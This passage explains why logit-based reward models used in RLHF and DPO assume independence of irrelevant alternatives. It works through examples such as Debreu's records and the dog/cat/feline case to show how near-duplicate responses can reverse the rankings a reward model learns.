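# Independence of irrelevant alternatives failures in language model preference data

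## What preference data are and what independence of irrelevant alternatives means

Preference data are records of which response people or AI judges preferred among several that a language model produced for the same prompt. Developers tune chatbots on these records so that they write more of what people like. Most methods for doing this rely on the logit model, a statistical model of choice that dates from the 1950s. It assumes that the odds of choosing one option over another are the same whatever else is on offer, which economists and psychologists call independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). This assumption is hard to defend for text, since almost any response has paraphrases that readers like about equally well.

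### From a prompt to a tuned model

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the message is complete. Running the same prompt twice therefore usually produces two different responses, and over many runs some responses will differ only in wording.

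An annotator then sees two or more of these responses together and either picks the best or ranks them. The responses in one query form a choice set. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on this kind of training, explains why developers collect these judgements. Many requests, such as one for a poem about a goldfish, have no right answer to check against, and people and models can judge which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one.

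Preference data are collected in different forms. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale that forced annotators to lean one way or the other, while Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, allowed ties. Image generators commonly let the user pick from many images. Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces the results to pairs of one chosen and one rejected response. Some pairs need no annotator. For example, a correct solution to a mathematics problem counts as preferred to a wrong one. Close calls are also common, and one of Lambert's examples is a pair of nearly identical ChatGPT answers from two test models.

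Next, developers fit a reward model, which gives each response *y* to a prompt a single score *r*(*y*). The link between scores and recorded choices is the logit formula. For a choice set *S*,

P(*y* | *S*) = exp *r*(*y*) / Σ exp *r*(*y*′),

where the sum runs over every response *y*′ in *S*. Three responses with scores of 1, 0 and 0 have exponentials of about 2.72, 1 and 1, so the formula gives them choice probabilities of about 58, 21 and 21 per cent. Adding the same number to all three scores changes nothing, because only differences between scores matter. Machine-learning researchers know the same formula as the softmax.

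Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) write this as minimising a loss, the sum of −ln P(*y* | *S*) over all records, where *y* is the response the annotator chose from *S*. The reward model is usually a neural network, so it can also score responses that no annotator saw.

With choice sets of two, the logit model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

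P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

If annotators choose A over B 75 times in 100, the odds are 3 to 1 and the best-fitting difference in score is ln 3, about 1.10. Under Bradley-Terry, these odds multiply, as Yellott (1977) shows in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*. If A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, then A must beat C by 6 to 1. The model therefore restricts even data made up only of pairwise comparisons.

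For rankings there is the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best response by the logit formula, sets it aside, picks the best of those that remain, and so on down. For *K* responses the probability of the whole order is a product:

P(*y*₁, then *y*₂, …, then *y*ₖ) = Π exp *r*(*y*ᵢ) / (exp *r*(*y*ᵢ) + … + exp *r*(*y*ₖ)), for *i* = 1 to *K*, with *y*ₖ the last response.

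If three responses have exponentiated scores of 3, 2 and 1, the chance of ranking them in that order is 3/6 × 2/3 × 1, or one third. Psychologists used this model long before chatbots existed. *Enumerative Theory for the Tsetlin Library* (2023), a mathematical paper that reviews applications of the model, mentions panels ranking seven shades of red by brightness, or five brands of chocolate chip cookie by taste. In the model, each item has a fixed true weight, and the randomness of the successive choices explains why the same person might give a slightly different order on another day.

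The last step is to tune the language model itself. Developers adjust it to maximise

average of *r*(*y*) − β × KL(tuned model, starting model),

where the average is over responses that the tuned model writes. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from those of the model before tuning, and β sets the price of moving. The whole sequence goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators need play no part in this last step. The reward model stands in for them, and if it scores a disliked response too highly, tuning makes that response more common.

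### Luce's condition

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce set out the assumption behind these formulas in a book of 1959. Take two options *a* and *b*, and any two choice sets *S* and *T* that both contain them. Luce's IIA is the condition that

P(*a* | *S*) / P(*b* | *S*) = P(*a* | *T*) / P(*b* | *T*).

Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, adding a third option may lower the probabilities of *a* and *b*, but it must lower both by the same proportion. The logit formula has this property because both probabilities have the same denominator. Dividing one by the other cancels it and leaves exp(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), which doesn't depend on any other option.

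The implication also runs the other way. Luce started from what he called the Choice Axiom: the probability of choosing *a* from a large set equals the probability that the choice falls somewhere in a smaller set *B*, times the probability of choosing *a* when only *B* is on offer. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, restate the two results that matter here. The axiom is equivalent to the constant ratio, and if every option has some chance of winning in every pair, the axiom holds exactly when there are scores that yield all the choice probabilities through the logit formula. So anyone who fits a logit model to preference data has assumed IIA, whether or not they meant to. (Economists usually reach the formula by another road, from random utilities with a particular distribution, the Gumbel.)

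If IIA holds, developers can use scores learned from pairs to predict choices among four or ten options, and can combine data from different question formats to fit one set of scores. If it fails, the question format can change the scores.

### Debreu's objection

*Enumerative Theory for the Tsetlin Library* notes that dissatisfaction with the axiom is widespread. It began almost immediately, when the economist Gérard Debreu reviewed Luce's book in 1960 and offered a counterexample about gramophone records, which Kruis, Maris and colleagues (2019) quote at length in *The physics of (ir)rational choice*. A listener can choose a Debussy quartet or one of two recordings of Beethoven's eighth symphony, made by the same orchestra under different conductors. When the choice is between the Debussy and either one of the Beethoven recordings, the listener picks the Debussy with probability 3/5. When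 the choice is between the two Beethoven recordings, the listener picks each with probability 1/2.

When all three recordings are offered, Luce's condition fixes the odds at 3 to 2 to 2, so the probability of choosing the Debussy is 3/7, about 43 per cent. A listener who preferred Debussy to Beethoven now prefers Beethoven, only because the shop stocks a second recording of the same symphony. We would naturally expect the Debussy to keep its 3/5 and the two Beethoven recordings to get 1/5 each. According to Kruis and colleagues, later experiments with comparable choices confirmed that expectation.

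Most later writers use buses in the example, and often credit Debreu with that version too. A commuter is equally likely to take a train or a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its colour. Under Luce's condition, the commuter must now take each option a third of the time, so the train loses a third of its passengers. A commuter who does not care about colour would still take the train half the time and each bus a quarter of the time.

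Real cases can fall in between. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) proposes a model in which the train's share can lie anywhere from a third to a half, depending on one parameter. Text may also produce intermediate cases, since two responses can make the same point but differ a little in tone or length.

*Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) gives a version in which adding buses makes the train the most frequent choice. Suppose a traveller offered the train and any one of three buses picks the bus 60 per cent of the time. When the train and all three buses are available, the traveller picks each bus 20 per cent of the time and the train 40 per cent. No set of logit scores can reproduce both results. Scores fitted to the pairwise choices would give the train a share of only 2/11, about 18 per cent, in the larger set. Scores fitted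 to choices from the larger set would rank the train above every bus, although each bus beats it head to head, and a reward model can misrank responses in the same way.

### Dog, cat and feline

Xu and colleagues apply the argument to language with three one-word responses guessing a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Half the population loves dogs and half loves cats. When offered only "dog" and "cat", people split evenly, and a logit model that gives both words equal scores predicts this split. If "feline" is added with the same score, the logit probability of "dog" falls from 1/2 to 1/3. But dog lovers have no reason to switch, and cat lovers split between two words for the same animal, so the true shares are 1/2 for "dog" and 1/4 for each of the others. The true ratio of "dog" to "cat" therefore rises from 1:1 to 2:1.

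Xu and colleagues conclude that human preferences over text violate IIA, because for any message there are others that are virtually equivalent to it. I take "virtually" to mean that a near-duplicate need only be similar enough to another response that annotators are almost indifferent between them.

Each person in the example obeys the Choice Axiom. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove a more general version of Luce's theorem that allows choice probabilities of zero. In that version, a chooser obeys the axiom by always picking from the options they like best and breaking ties consistently. Dog lovers do that, and so do cat lovers who toss a coin between "cat" and "feline". But the axiom fails when the two groups are pooled. Under the axiom, the probability of "dog" among all three would be its share against "cat" (1/2) times the probability that the choice is "dog" or "cat" (3/4), which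 is 3/8, but the actual probability is 1/2. A reward model with one score per response models the pooled choices, so a violation of IIA in preference data need not mean that any annotator was careless or inconsistent.

### Arrow's condition and independence of clones

Luce's condition is easy to confuse with one from voting theory that is also called independence of irrelevant alternatives. In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can combine individual rankings into a collective one while meeting a few basic fairness criteria. One of them, the independence criterion, requires that the group's ranking of *x* against *y* depend only on how each member ranks *x* against *y*. Arrow's condition applies to rules for combining rankings, whereas Luce's describes how often people choose each option.

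In a hypothetical group of 100 annotators, 40 love dogs and rank "dog" first. The other 60 love cats and rank "dog" last, with 30 putting "cat" first and 30 putting "feline" first. When offered only "dog" and "cat", 40 choose "dog" and 60 choose "cat". When "feline" is added, 40 choose "dog", 30 choose "cat" and 30 choose "feline". Adding "feline" changes the ratio of "dog" to "cat" from 2:3 to 4:3, so the group's choices violate Luce's IIA.

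We can check Arrow's condition only after choosing a voting rule. Ranking the words by their number of first places puts "dog" ahead of "cat" by 40 to 30. If the 30 annotators who had "feline" first then decide they prefer "cat" to "feline", "cat" leads by 60 to 40, even though no annotator has changed their mind about "dog" against "cat". Counting first places therefore breaks Arrow's condition. A majority vote between "dog" and "cat" gives 60 to 40 for "cat" both before and after the change, and satisfies the condition, even though the annotators' choices violated Luce's condition all along.

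Some of the confusion goes back to Luce, who in 1977 called the Choice Axiom "a natural probabilistic formulation" of Arrow's principle. The economist Paramesh Ray had objected in 1973 that Luce's condition belongs in "a different category altogether". Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove a formal link between the Choice Axiom and a different principle named after Arrow, which concerns a single chooser rather than a collective ranking. It requires that the choice stay the same when options the chooser would not have picked are removed.

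Independence of clones requires that adding copies of a candidate not change the collective result. In voting theory, clones are candidates that every voter ranks next to one another. For example, "cat" and "feline" would be clones if all 100 annotators ranked them next to each other. Near-duplicate responses are approximate clones. Counting first places also fails this requirement. "Cat" beats "dog" by 60 to 40 when "feline" is not on the ballot, but when "feline" is added, "dog" wins with 40 because "cat" and "feline" split the other 60.

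Gul and colleagues state a closely related requirement for choice probabilities, which they call elimination of duplicates. Adding a duplicate of an existing option should not change the probabilities of unrelated options. The 100 annotators' choices satisfy this requirement, since "dog" gets 40 per cent with or without "feline". A logit model cannot meet it. If the model's scores make "cat" a 60 to 40 favourite over "dog", adding "feline" with the same score as "cat" lowers the probability of "dog" from 40 to 25 per cent. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026), which studies models that choose among a fixed list of options, measures this loss, calls it "option splitting", and attributes it to the softmax.

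Luce's IIA and independence of clones conflict when applied to choice probabilities, although both can sound like the idea that extra options should not matter. Suppose a copy of "cat" is added to a set that includes "cat" and "dog", and the copy is as likely to be chosen as the original. Luce's condition keeps the ratios between the existing options fixed, so "dog" and every other option must lose probability. "Dog" can keep its share, as independence of clones requires, only if the ratio of "dog" to "cat" changes.

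## Why logit reward models assume the property

A logit model lowers the probability of "dog" when "feline" joins "cat" because of how it assumes annotators differ. Economists derive the logit formula from a random utility model, in which each chooser takes the option with the highest utility and utilities vary at random. IIA follows from the derivation's assumption about how utilities vary.

### The Gumbel derivation

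The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a random utility model in 1927. In a simple version, the utility of a response *y* is

U(*y*) = *r*(*y*) + X(*y*),

where *r*(*y*) is a fixed score and X(*y*) is random noise. Thurstone had in mind one person whose impressions vary from trial to trial. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, points out that the same mathematics describes a population whose members have fixed but different tastes, with the experimenter drawing one member at random for each choice. In preference data the noise can stand for both, since annotators differ from one another and the same annotator may waver.

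The logit formula follows if the noise terms are independent and all have the standard Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below *x* is exp(−exp(−*x*)). Its density is bell-shaped with a longer tail on the right. The distribution is also called the double exponential or the extreme value distribution, and McFadden's survey calls it the Weibull.

Yellott gives a short proof by the psychologists Holman and Marley, which amounts to turning the choice into a race. Suppose each response has a bell that rings after a random waiting time Y(*y*), which follows the exponential distribution with an average of 1. The negative logarithm of such a time has the Gumbel distribution, so we can write X(*y*) = −ln Y(*y*). If *v*(*y*) stands for exp *r*(*y*), the utility becomes −ln(Y(*y*)/*v*(*y*)), and the response with the highest utility is the one with the shortest time Y(*y*)/*v*(*y*).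 Dividing by *v*(*y*) speeds up the bell, which now rings at an average rate of *v*(*y*). The probability that *y* rings first is

P(*y* | *S*) = ∫ *v*(*y*) exp(−*v*(*y*)*t*) × Π exp(−*v*(*y*′)*t*) d*t* = *v*(*y*) / Σ *v*(*y*′).

The integral covers all times *t* from zero upwards, the product covers the other responses in *S*, and the sum covers every response in *S*. Inside the integral, the first factor is the probability density of *y* ringing at time *t*, and the product is the probability that no other bell has rung by then. Multiplying those probabilities is valid only if the noise terms are independent.

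Independence means that, once we know the scores, an annotator's liking for "cat" doesn't help predict the same annotator's liking for "feline". Adding "feline" therefore adds a second independent noise draw for the same answer. The largest of *k* independent Gumbel utilities with the same score is itself a Gumbel utility whose score is higher by ln *k*. If "cat", "feline" and "dog" all have the same score, the two cat words together are chosen as often as a single response with ln 2 ≈ 0.69 added to its score, and the probability of choosing "dog" falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If the two cat words shared one draw, that probability would stay at 1/2. *Forecasting new product penetration with flexible substitution patterns* (Brownstone and Train, 1999) also traces IIA to the independence of the noise.

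Yellott notes that adding the same random amount to every utility makes the utilities correlated but changes no choice. For example, an annotator who likes everything more on a good day still picks the same response. Correlation becomes a problem when two responses share noise that a third does not.

### The uniqueness results

McFadden proved in 1974 that, if the noise terms are independent and identically distributed, only the Gumbel distribution yields the logit formula. His proof needed an extra technical condition, which holds, for example, when the distribution's Fourier transform is never zero. Yellott proved in 1977, without this condition, that a model with independent, identically distributed noise agrees with Luce's Choice Axiom on every choice set drawn from three or more options if and only if the noise is Gumbel, with any location and scale. Yellott assumed only that the probability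 of preferring one option to another rises continuously and strictly with the difference in their scores.

The theorem needs choice sets of three because pairwise choices give information only about the difference between two noise terms. Bradley-Terry holds whenever that difference has the logistic distribution, and the Gumbel is not the only distribution with logistic differences. Yellott cites one that the statistician R. G. Laha constructed in 1964, whose formula fills at least a page, but the simplest alternative is a Gumbel with its sign reversed. Take three responses with exponentiated scores of 2, 1 and 1. Under either Gumbel or reversed Gumbel noise, the first response beats each of the others two thirds of the time. When all three are available, Gumbel noise gives shares of 50, 25 and 25 per cent, but reversed Gumbel noise gives about 53.3, 23.3 and 23.3. The odds between the first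 two responses rise from 2:1 to 16:7, so IIA fails even though every pair fits Bradley-Terry exactly.

Experiments with three options are enough to identify Gumbel noise, but not to distinguish every pair of noise distributions. *A note on equivalent Thurstone models* proves that for any number *n*, there are two noise distributions that give the same choice probabilities in all experiments with *n* options but different probabilities with *n* + 1.

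Only Gumbel noise produces logit probabilities if the noise is independent across options, but without independence this result is false. Adding the same random amount to every option's utility leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so infinitely many models with correlated noise also produce logit probabilities. Developers can therefore fit a logit model without assuming Gumbel noise. Xu and colleagues omit the independence condition, which makes their statement of the result too broad.

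Yellott also argues for the Gumbel. Suppose a host offers one serving each of coffee, tea and milk, and then puts out *k* identical servings of each instead. It seems reasonable that the probability of choosing coffee should not change. Among models with independent, identically distributed noise, only the Gumbel guarantees this for all scores and every *k*. But language models do not produce equal numbers of paraphrases of every answer. If the options are ten paraphrases of one answer and a single version of another, all with the same score, the logit formula gives the ten a combined probability of 10/11.

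### Proportional substitution

Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot for advice about Rome. Annotators choose a detailed itinerary 50 per cent of the time, a short list of sights 30 per cent and a question about the traveller's budget 20 per cent. A fourth response is then added, and annotators choose it 20 per cent of the time. Under the logit formula, the original three must divide the remaining 80 per cent in their old ratios, which leaves them with 40, 24 and 16 per cent. Each loses a fifth of its share, however similar the new response is to any of them.

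If the new response is a rewording of the itinerary, it should mostly attract annotators who liked the itinerary. In the extreme case, all of its 20 points come from the itinerary, which leaves the itinerary and the list of sights with 30 per cent each, and the budget question and the new response with 20 per cent each. The odds of the itinerary against the list then fall from 5:3 to 1:1. If the new response is a rewording of the budget question, the budget question should lose most. A logit model predicts the same losses in both cases, with 10 points coming from the itinerary, 6 from the list and 4 from the question.

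Marketing researchers meet the same problem when they forecast sales. Steenburgh (2008), in *The Invariant Proportion of Substitution Property (IPS) of Discrete-Choice Models*, explains that under IIA a new laptop draws the same proportion of its buyers from a given rival whatever its design. In an example from Brownstone and Train, IIA implies that a small electric car takes the same fraction of customers from large luxury petrol cars as from small petrol cars, among households that look alike in the data. Brownstone and Train argue that researchers should learn from data which products replace which, but a logit model fixes this pattern in advance.

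### From the formula to the training loss

Developers fit a reward model by minimising cross-entropy loss. For a single record, the slope of this loss with respect to a response's score is that response's predicted probability, minus 1 if the annotator chose it. If each response has its own freely adjustable score, these slopes sum to zero across records at the minimum, so the fitted model predicts the right total number of choices for every response, though not necessarily the right number within each choice set.

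Suppose a population is half dog lovers and half cat lovers, and the data contain 100 choices between "dog" and "cat" and 100 choices among "dog", "cat" and "feline". The best-fitting exponentiated scores are 1 for "dog", 0.75 for "cat" and about 0.58 for "feline".

| Choice set | Word | Actual choices | Choices predicted by the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two words | dog | 50 | 57.1 |
| Two words | cat | 50 | 42.9 |
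| Three words | dog | 50 | 42.9 |
| Three words | cat | 25 | 32.1 |
| Three words | feline | 25 | 25.0 |

The model matches the totals of 100, 75 and 25 exactly, but it overestimates "dog" in the pair and underestimates it among the three. It also scores "dog" above "cat" and "cat" above "feline", although the population would split evenly on every pair. Collecting more records in the same proportions would not change these scores.

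The Plackett-Luce probability of a ranking is a product of logit probabilities, so the ranking loss, which is its negative logarithm, is a sum of cross-entropy losses, one for each choice from the responses that remain. If three responses have exponentiated scores of 3, 2 and 1, the loss for ranking them in that order is −ln(3/6) − ln(2/3), or about 0.69 + 0.41. The same scores apply at every stage of the race because exponential waiting times have no memory. Once one bell has rung, the remaining waiting times for the others have the same distributions as at the start.

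In *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking*, Li, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) recall Yellott's result that sorting independent Gumbel utilities from highest to lowest gives exactly the Plackett-Luce model. They add that under this model it makes no difference whether an annotator ranks only the responses in the choice set or ranks a larger collection from which a researcher then deletes the rest. Adding "feline" to the choice set therefore can't affect how often the model has annotators ranking "dog" above "cat".

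A logit model that satisfies IIA for choices of the best response generally does not satisfy it for choices of the worst. Choosing the lowest utility is the same as choosing the highest after reversing every sign, and Gumbel noise no longer has a Gumbel distribution when its sign is reversed. With exponentiated scores of 2, 1 and 1, the first response is the worse of a pair a third of the time, so its odds against the other response are 1:2. Among all three, it is the worst a sixth of the time and each of the others is the worst 5/12 of the time, which changes the odds to 2:5. Luce proved in 1959 that no model with independent, identically distributed noise can satisfy IIA for both the best and the worst choice, unless all options are equally likely. Developers who ask annotators for both therefore cannot fit both sets of answers with the logit formula if the answers come from the same utilities.

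### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does away with the separate reward model. It adjusts the language model directly on the preference data. The assumption survives because DPO takes its score from the same tuning objective as RLHF. For a given prompt, write π(*y*) for the probability that the tuned model produces *y*, and π₀(*y*) for the probability under the reference model, usually the model before tuning. The objective is to maximise

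Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)).

Now define a new distribution

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting it turns the objective into β ln Z − β KL(π, π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best tuned model is therefore π\* itself. Solving its definition for the score gives

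*r*(*y*) = β ln(π\*(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + β ln Z.

So the score of a response is β times the logarithm of how many times more probable tuning has made it, plus a constant. Calculating Z would require a sum over every possible response, which is out of the question. But Z is the same for all responses to one prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so it cancels:

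P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) + β ln(π(B)/π₀(B)))).

DPO minimises the negative logarithm of this probability for the recorded choices. If 75 per cent of annotators prefer A to B, an exact fit requires a score difference of ln 3. With β at 0.1, the ratio of A's probability to B's must then grow by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

The constant also cancels in larger choice sets, where the probability of choosing *y* is proportional to (π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) raised to the power β. This is again a logit model, so it satisfies IIA. Raising the probability of one response lowers the probabilities of others, since they must add up to 1, but each response still has a single score that applies in every choice set.

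### Why a larger network does not help

A reward model usually takes one prompt and one response and produces one number. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) prove that such a neural network can approach the true preference probabilities as data accumulate, assuming that a smooth true reward function generates those probabilities through the Bradley-Terry formula. If no set of scores could generate the choices through this formula, there is no true reward function for the network to approach, however large it is.

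For a fixed set of responses, any such network can do no better than give each response its best-fitting score. The calculation for "dog", "cat" and "feline" already used such scores and still got both choice sets wrong. More capacity helps a network score unfamiliar responses, but it doesn't let the network change the score of "cat" when "feline" is also an option.

Replacing the logit formula with another function of the scores does not solve the problem either. McFadden illustrates this with a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour, a counterpart of "dog", "cat" and "feline". People split evenly between the options in every pair, so all three must have the same score, and any formula that uses only the scores gives them equal probabilities when all three are offered. But half the people choose the pony. A probit model with independent normal noise fails for the same reason. Brownstone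 and Train explain that the logit formula can reproduce any pattern of choice if an option's score may depend on the attributes of the others. The result, however, may no longer be a random utility model.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model does not need accurate probabilities, because picking the best of several responses requires only the right order. This holds when a developer generates a batch of responses and keeps the one with the highest score. But tuning with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the differences between scores, because it multiplies each response's probability by exp(*r*(*y*)/β). A violation of IIA can even make the order wrong, as the fitted scores for the three pet words show.

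### What the model imposes on pairs

Because odds multiply under Bradley-Terry, the odds of *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a* have a product of 1. With *p*(*a*,*b*) for the probability of preferring *a* to *b*, this gives the product rule:

*p*(*a*,*b*) *p*(*b*,*c*) *p*(*c*,*a*) = *p*(*b*,*a*) *p*(*c*,*b*) *p*(*a*,*c*).

In a logit model, any two of the pairwise preferences among three responses determine the third. If the odds are 2 to 1 that A is preferred to B and 3 to 1 that B is preferred to C, then A is preferred to C with probability 6/7, or 85.7 per cent. Thurstone's model with independent normal noise of equal variance has a similar rule and gives 86.5 per cent, so researchers can rarely distinguish the two models using pairwise data.

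Preferences between near-duplicates can lead to large violations of the product rule. Suppose annotators are evenly split between responses A and B, B contains a typing error, and 95 per cent prefer a corrected copy of B to the original. The rule then implies that 95 per cent prefer the corrected copy to A. But people who liked A for its content have little reason to change their minds over a typing error, so the true figure should be close to 50 per cent.

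Developers seldom see such a contradiction because they rarely collect all three comparisons. Sun and colleagues note that each response in a typical dataset appears in only one comparison. Testing the product rule requires data in which the same responses appear in several comparisons, and without such data the model's implied preferences go unchecked.

These implied preferences can be fragile. Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, calculate how much the third preference moves when one of the other two changes slightly. For Bradley-Terry the slope of *p*(*a*,*c*) with respect to *p*(*a*,*b*) is

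*p*(*b*,*c*)(1 − *p*(*b*,*c*)) / (*p*(*a*,*b*) + *p*(*b*,*c*) − 2*p*(*a*,*b*)*p*(*b*,*c*) − 1)².

In the paper's example, *a* has a 99 per cent chance against *b*, and *b* has a 2 per cent chance against *c*. The implied chance of *a* against *c* is 67 per cent, and its slope with respect to the first preference is about 22. Two training runs could easily produce slightly different values for that first preference. If one run learns 98.01 per cent and the other 99.99 per cent, the formula gives implied preferences of 50 per cent and 99.5 per cent respectively. (The paper prints 0.96 for the latter, which does not follow from the formula.) The implied preference shifts this much because going from 98.01 to 99.99 per cent raises the odds of *a* against *b* from about 49:1 to 9,999:1.

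High sensitivity requires strong preferences in opposite directions. If *b* instead had a 98 per cent chance against *c*, the slope would be only about 0.02. If all combinations of the two known preferences are counted equally, Xu and Kankanhalli's formula for the area implies that the slope exceeds 2 in about 7 per cent of them and exceeds 10 in about 0.3 per cent. Real datasets may contain more or fewer combinations with such steep slopes. Xu and Kankanhalli also prove that arbitrarily steep slopes occur in any smooth model based on score differences, so replacing the logit formula with a probit would not remove them.

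Even perfect agreement with the product rule would not establish IIA for larger choice sets. In McFadden's example, every pairwise probability is 1/2, so both sides of the rule equal 1/8. Bradley-Terry fits all three pairs exactly with equal scores. Those scores predict that each option will get a third of the choices when all three are available, but the pony gets half. A developer with only pairwise data could not detect this error, however many comparisons the annotators made.

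## How near-duplicate responses reverse the learned reward

Adding a third response to the choice set can make a reward model rank the less popular of two answers first. Xu and colleagues work out when this happens in their paper *RLHF and IIA*. They also describe how methods that use a language model's own probabilities as scores can fail even when annotators only compare pairs. The paper first appeared in December 2023 and was included in a 2024 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML.

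### Two tastes and three responses

The paper's model has two categories of responses and two types of people. Each type likes every response in its own category equally and gets nothing from the other category. Given a set of responses, a person picks at random among those in the category they like, or among all of them if none are in that category. Xu and colleagues give the example of political commentary, where conservative and liberal readers each want their own side's view. The model is deliberately crude and represents the extreme case of near-duplicates, since people are completely indifferent between two responses in the same category.

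Suppose 60 per cent of annotators like *y*₁ and *y*₂ equally and prefer both to *y*₃, while the other 40 per cent prefer *y*₃. When annotators choose among all three, the majority splits evenly and the choice probabilities are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A logit model can reproduce these probabilities exactly by scoring *y*₃ higher than the others by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. If annotators see only *y*₂ and *y*₃, they split 60 to 40, and the best-fitting score of *y*₃ is lower than that of *y*₂ by ln(3/2), or about 0.41. Adding *y*₁ therefore reverses the order of *y*₂ and *y*₃.

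The scores from the triple describe the recorded choices perfectly, and annotators do pick *y*₃ most often from that set. But they rank the wrong response first for a chatbot, which shows its user only one response, because 60 per cent of users would rather see *y*₁ than *y*₃.

Tuning then magnifies the error. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, a score difference of ln(4/3) changes the odds between the two kinds of response by a factor of (4/3)¹⁰, or about 18. A starting model that writes the majority's kind of response 80 per cent of the time would do so only 18 per cent of the time after tuning. Xu and colleagues prove that this share falls to zero as data accumulate. Their result depends on a tuning objective that multiplies the average reward, but not the penalty, by the number of records, so the penalty matters less as the dataset grows. With a fixed β, the damage is limited but can still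 be large.

The reversal occurs even if the majority splits unevenly between *y*₁ and *y*₂, provided the reward model must give both the same score. Such a model can match only their combined share of 60 per cent, so it again scores *y*₃ higher by ln(4/3). If the model can tell them apart, an uneven split helps the more popular one. For example, if the majority chooses *y*₁ three times as often as *y*₂, the shares are 45, 15 and 40 per cent, so *y*₁ stays first and *y*₂ falls to last.

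### The condition for a reversal

Developers do not usually show the same triple in every query. They draw responses from a language model, so some choice sets contain mostly one kind of answer and others contain a mixture. Let *z* be the share of sampled responses that are of the majority's type, *K* the size of the choice set, and *p*(1) the share of people in the majority. Xu and colleagues prove that, for *K* of at least 3 and enough data, the reward model ranks the minority's type higher whenever

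*p*(1) < F(*z*) = (*z* − *z*ᴷ) / (1 − *z*ᴷ − (1 − *z*)ᴷ).

F(*z*) is the average share of majority-type responses in choice sets that contain both types. We can ignore sets with only one type because they give no information about which type people prefer. The denominator is the probability that a set contains both. The numerator is the overall share *z* minus *z*ᴷ, the contribution of sets made up entirely of the majority's type.

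In a mixed set, a response of the majority's type wins with probability *p*(1), however many such responses the set contains. But a logit model with equal scores predicts that each type wins in proportion to its numbers, which means the majority's type wins a fraction F(*z*) of the time. If the true fraction is smaller than F(*z*), lowering the score of the majority's type improves the fit. In effect, a type's score depends on its wins per appearance, which near-duplicates reduce because they add appearances without adding wins.

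The table gives F(*z*) for several cases. A majority smaller than the figure shown ends up with the lower score.

| Share of samples of the majority's type (*z*) | *K* = 2 | *K* = 3 | *K* = 4 | *K* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

For pairs, F is 1/2 whatever the value of *z*, because a mixed pair always contains one response of each type. No majority is smaller than a half, so pairs always give the right order in this model. For triples, F is (1 + *z*)/3, and as choice sets grow, it tends to *z*. The reward model can't reverse a majority larger than (*K* − 1)/*K*, because a mixed set must have at least one response of the minority's type. For choice sets of four, that limit is 75 per cent.

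F rises with *z* for every *K* above 2, so a language model that writes more of what most people like is more likely to cause the failure. Its many popular answers split the majority's votes, while the occasional answer for the minority gets every minority vote. With ten responses per query and *z* at 0.9, the learned reward would rank the minority's answer higher even if 84 per cent of people preferred the other kind.

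For any *z* above a half, F(*z*) is less than *z*, so the order would survive if the starting model wrote each type exactly as often as people prefer it, making *z* equal to *p*(1). A reversal requires the model to over-produce the majority's type. But tuning for reward tends to cause this over-production, because it moves probability towards whatever scores highest. Developers who collect data in rounds, each time from the latest model, could therefore get the right order at first and a reversed one later. The reversal would then make the majority's type scarce, which would raise its score in the following round. This cycle is an inference from the formula, and Xu and colleagues do not simulate it.

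Xu and colleagues' simulations start with a model that over-produces responses of the majority's type, with *p*(1) = 0.6 and *z* = 0.8. There are 10 possible responses of that type and 100 of the other. When choice sets have two responses and the dataset is large, both RLHF and DPO produce language models that consistently write what the majority likes. With larger choice sets, the models consistently write what the minority likes. Each result is an average over 100 runs.

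By their own formula, F(0.8) is 0.6 for *K* = 3, so these settings put triples exactly on the boundary. The two types should then get equal scores in the limit, and chance differences in the sample should decide which one tuning favours. Sets of four are the smallest that clearly satisfy the condition. The best fit for these sets gives a minority-type response an exponentiated score about 1.35 times that of a majority-type response. The reward model would then predict that 57 per cent of people prefer the minority's answer in a direct comparison, when 40 per cent actually do.

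DPO fails under the same condition as RLHF. Xu and colleagues prove that the two methods lead to the same tuned model if the reward model has a best fit, so dropping the separate reward model does not prevent the failure. They add that ΨPO, the wider family of methods that includes DPO, fails in the same way when queries contain more than two responses.

### The experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

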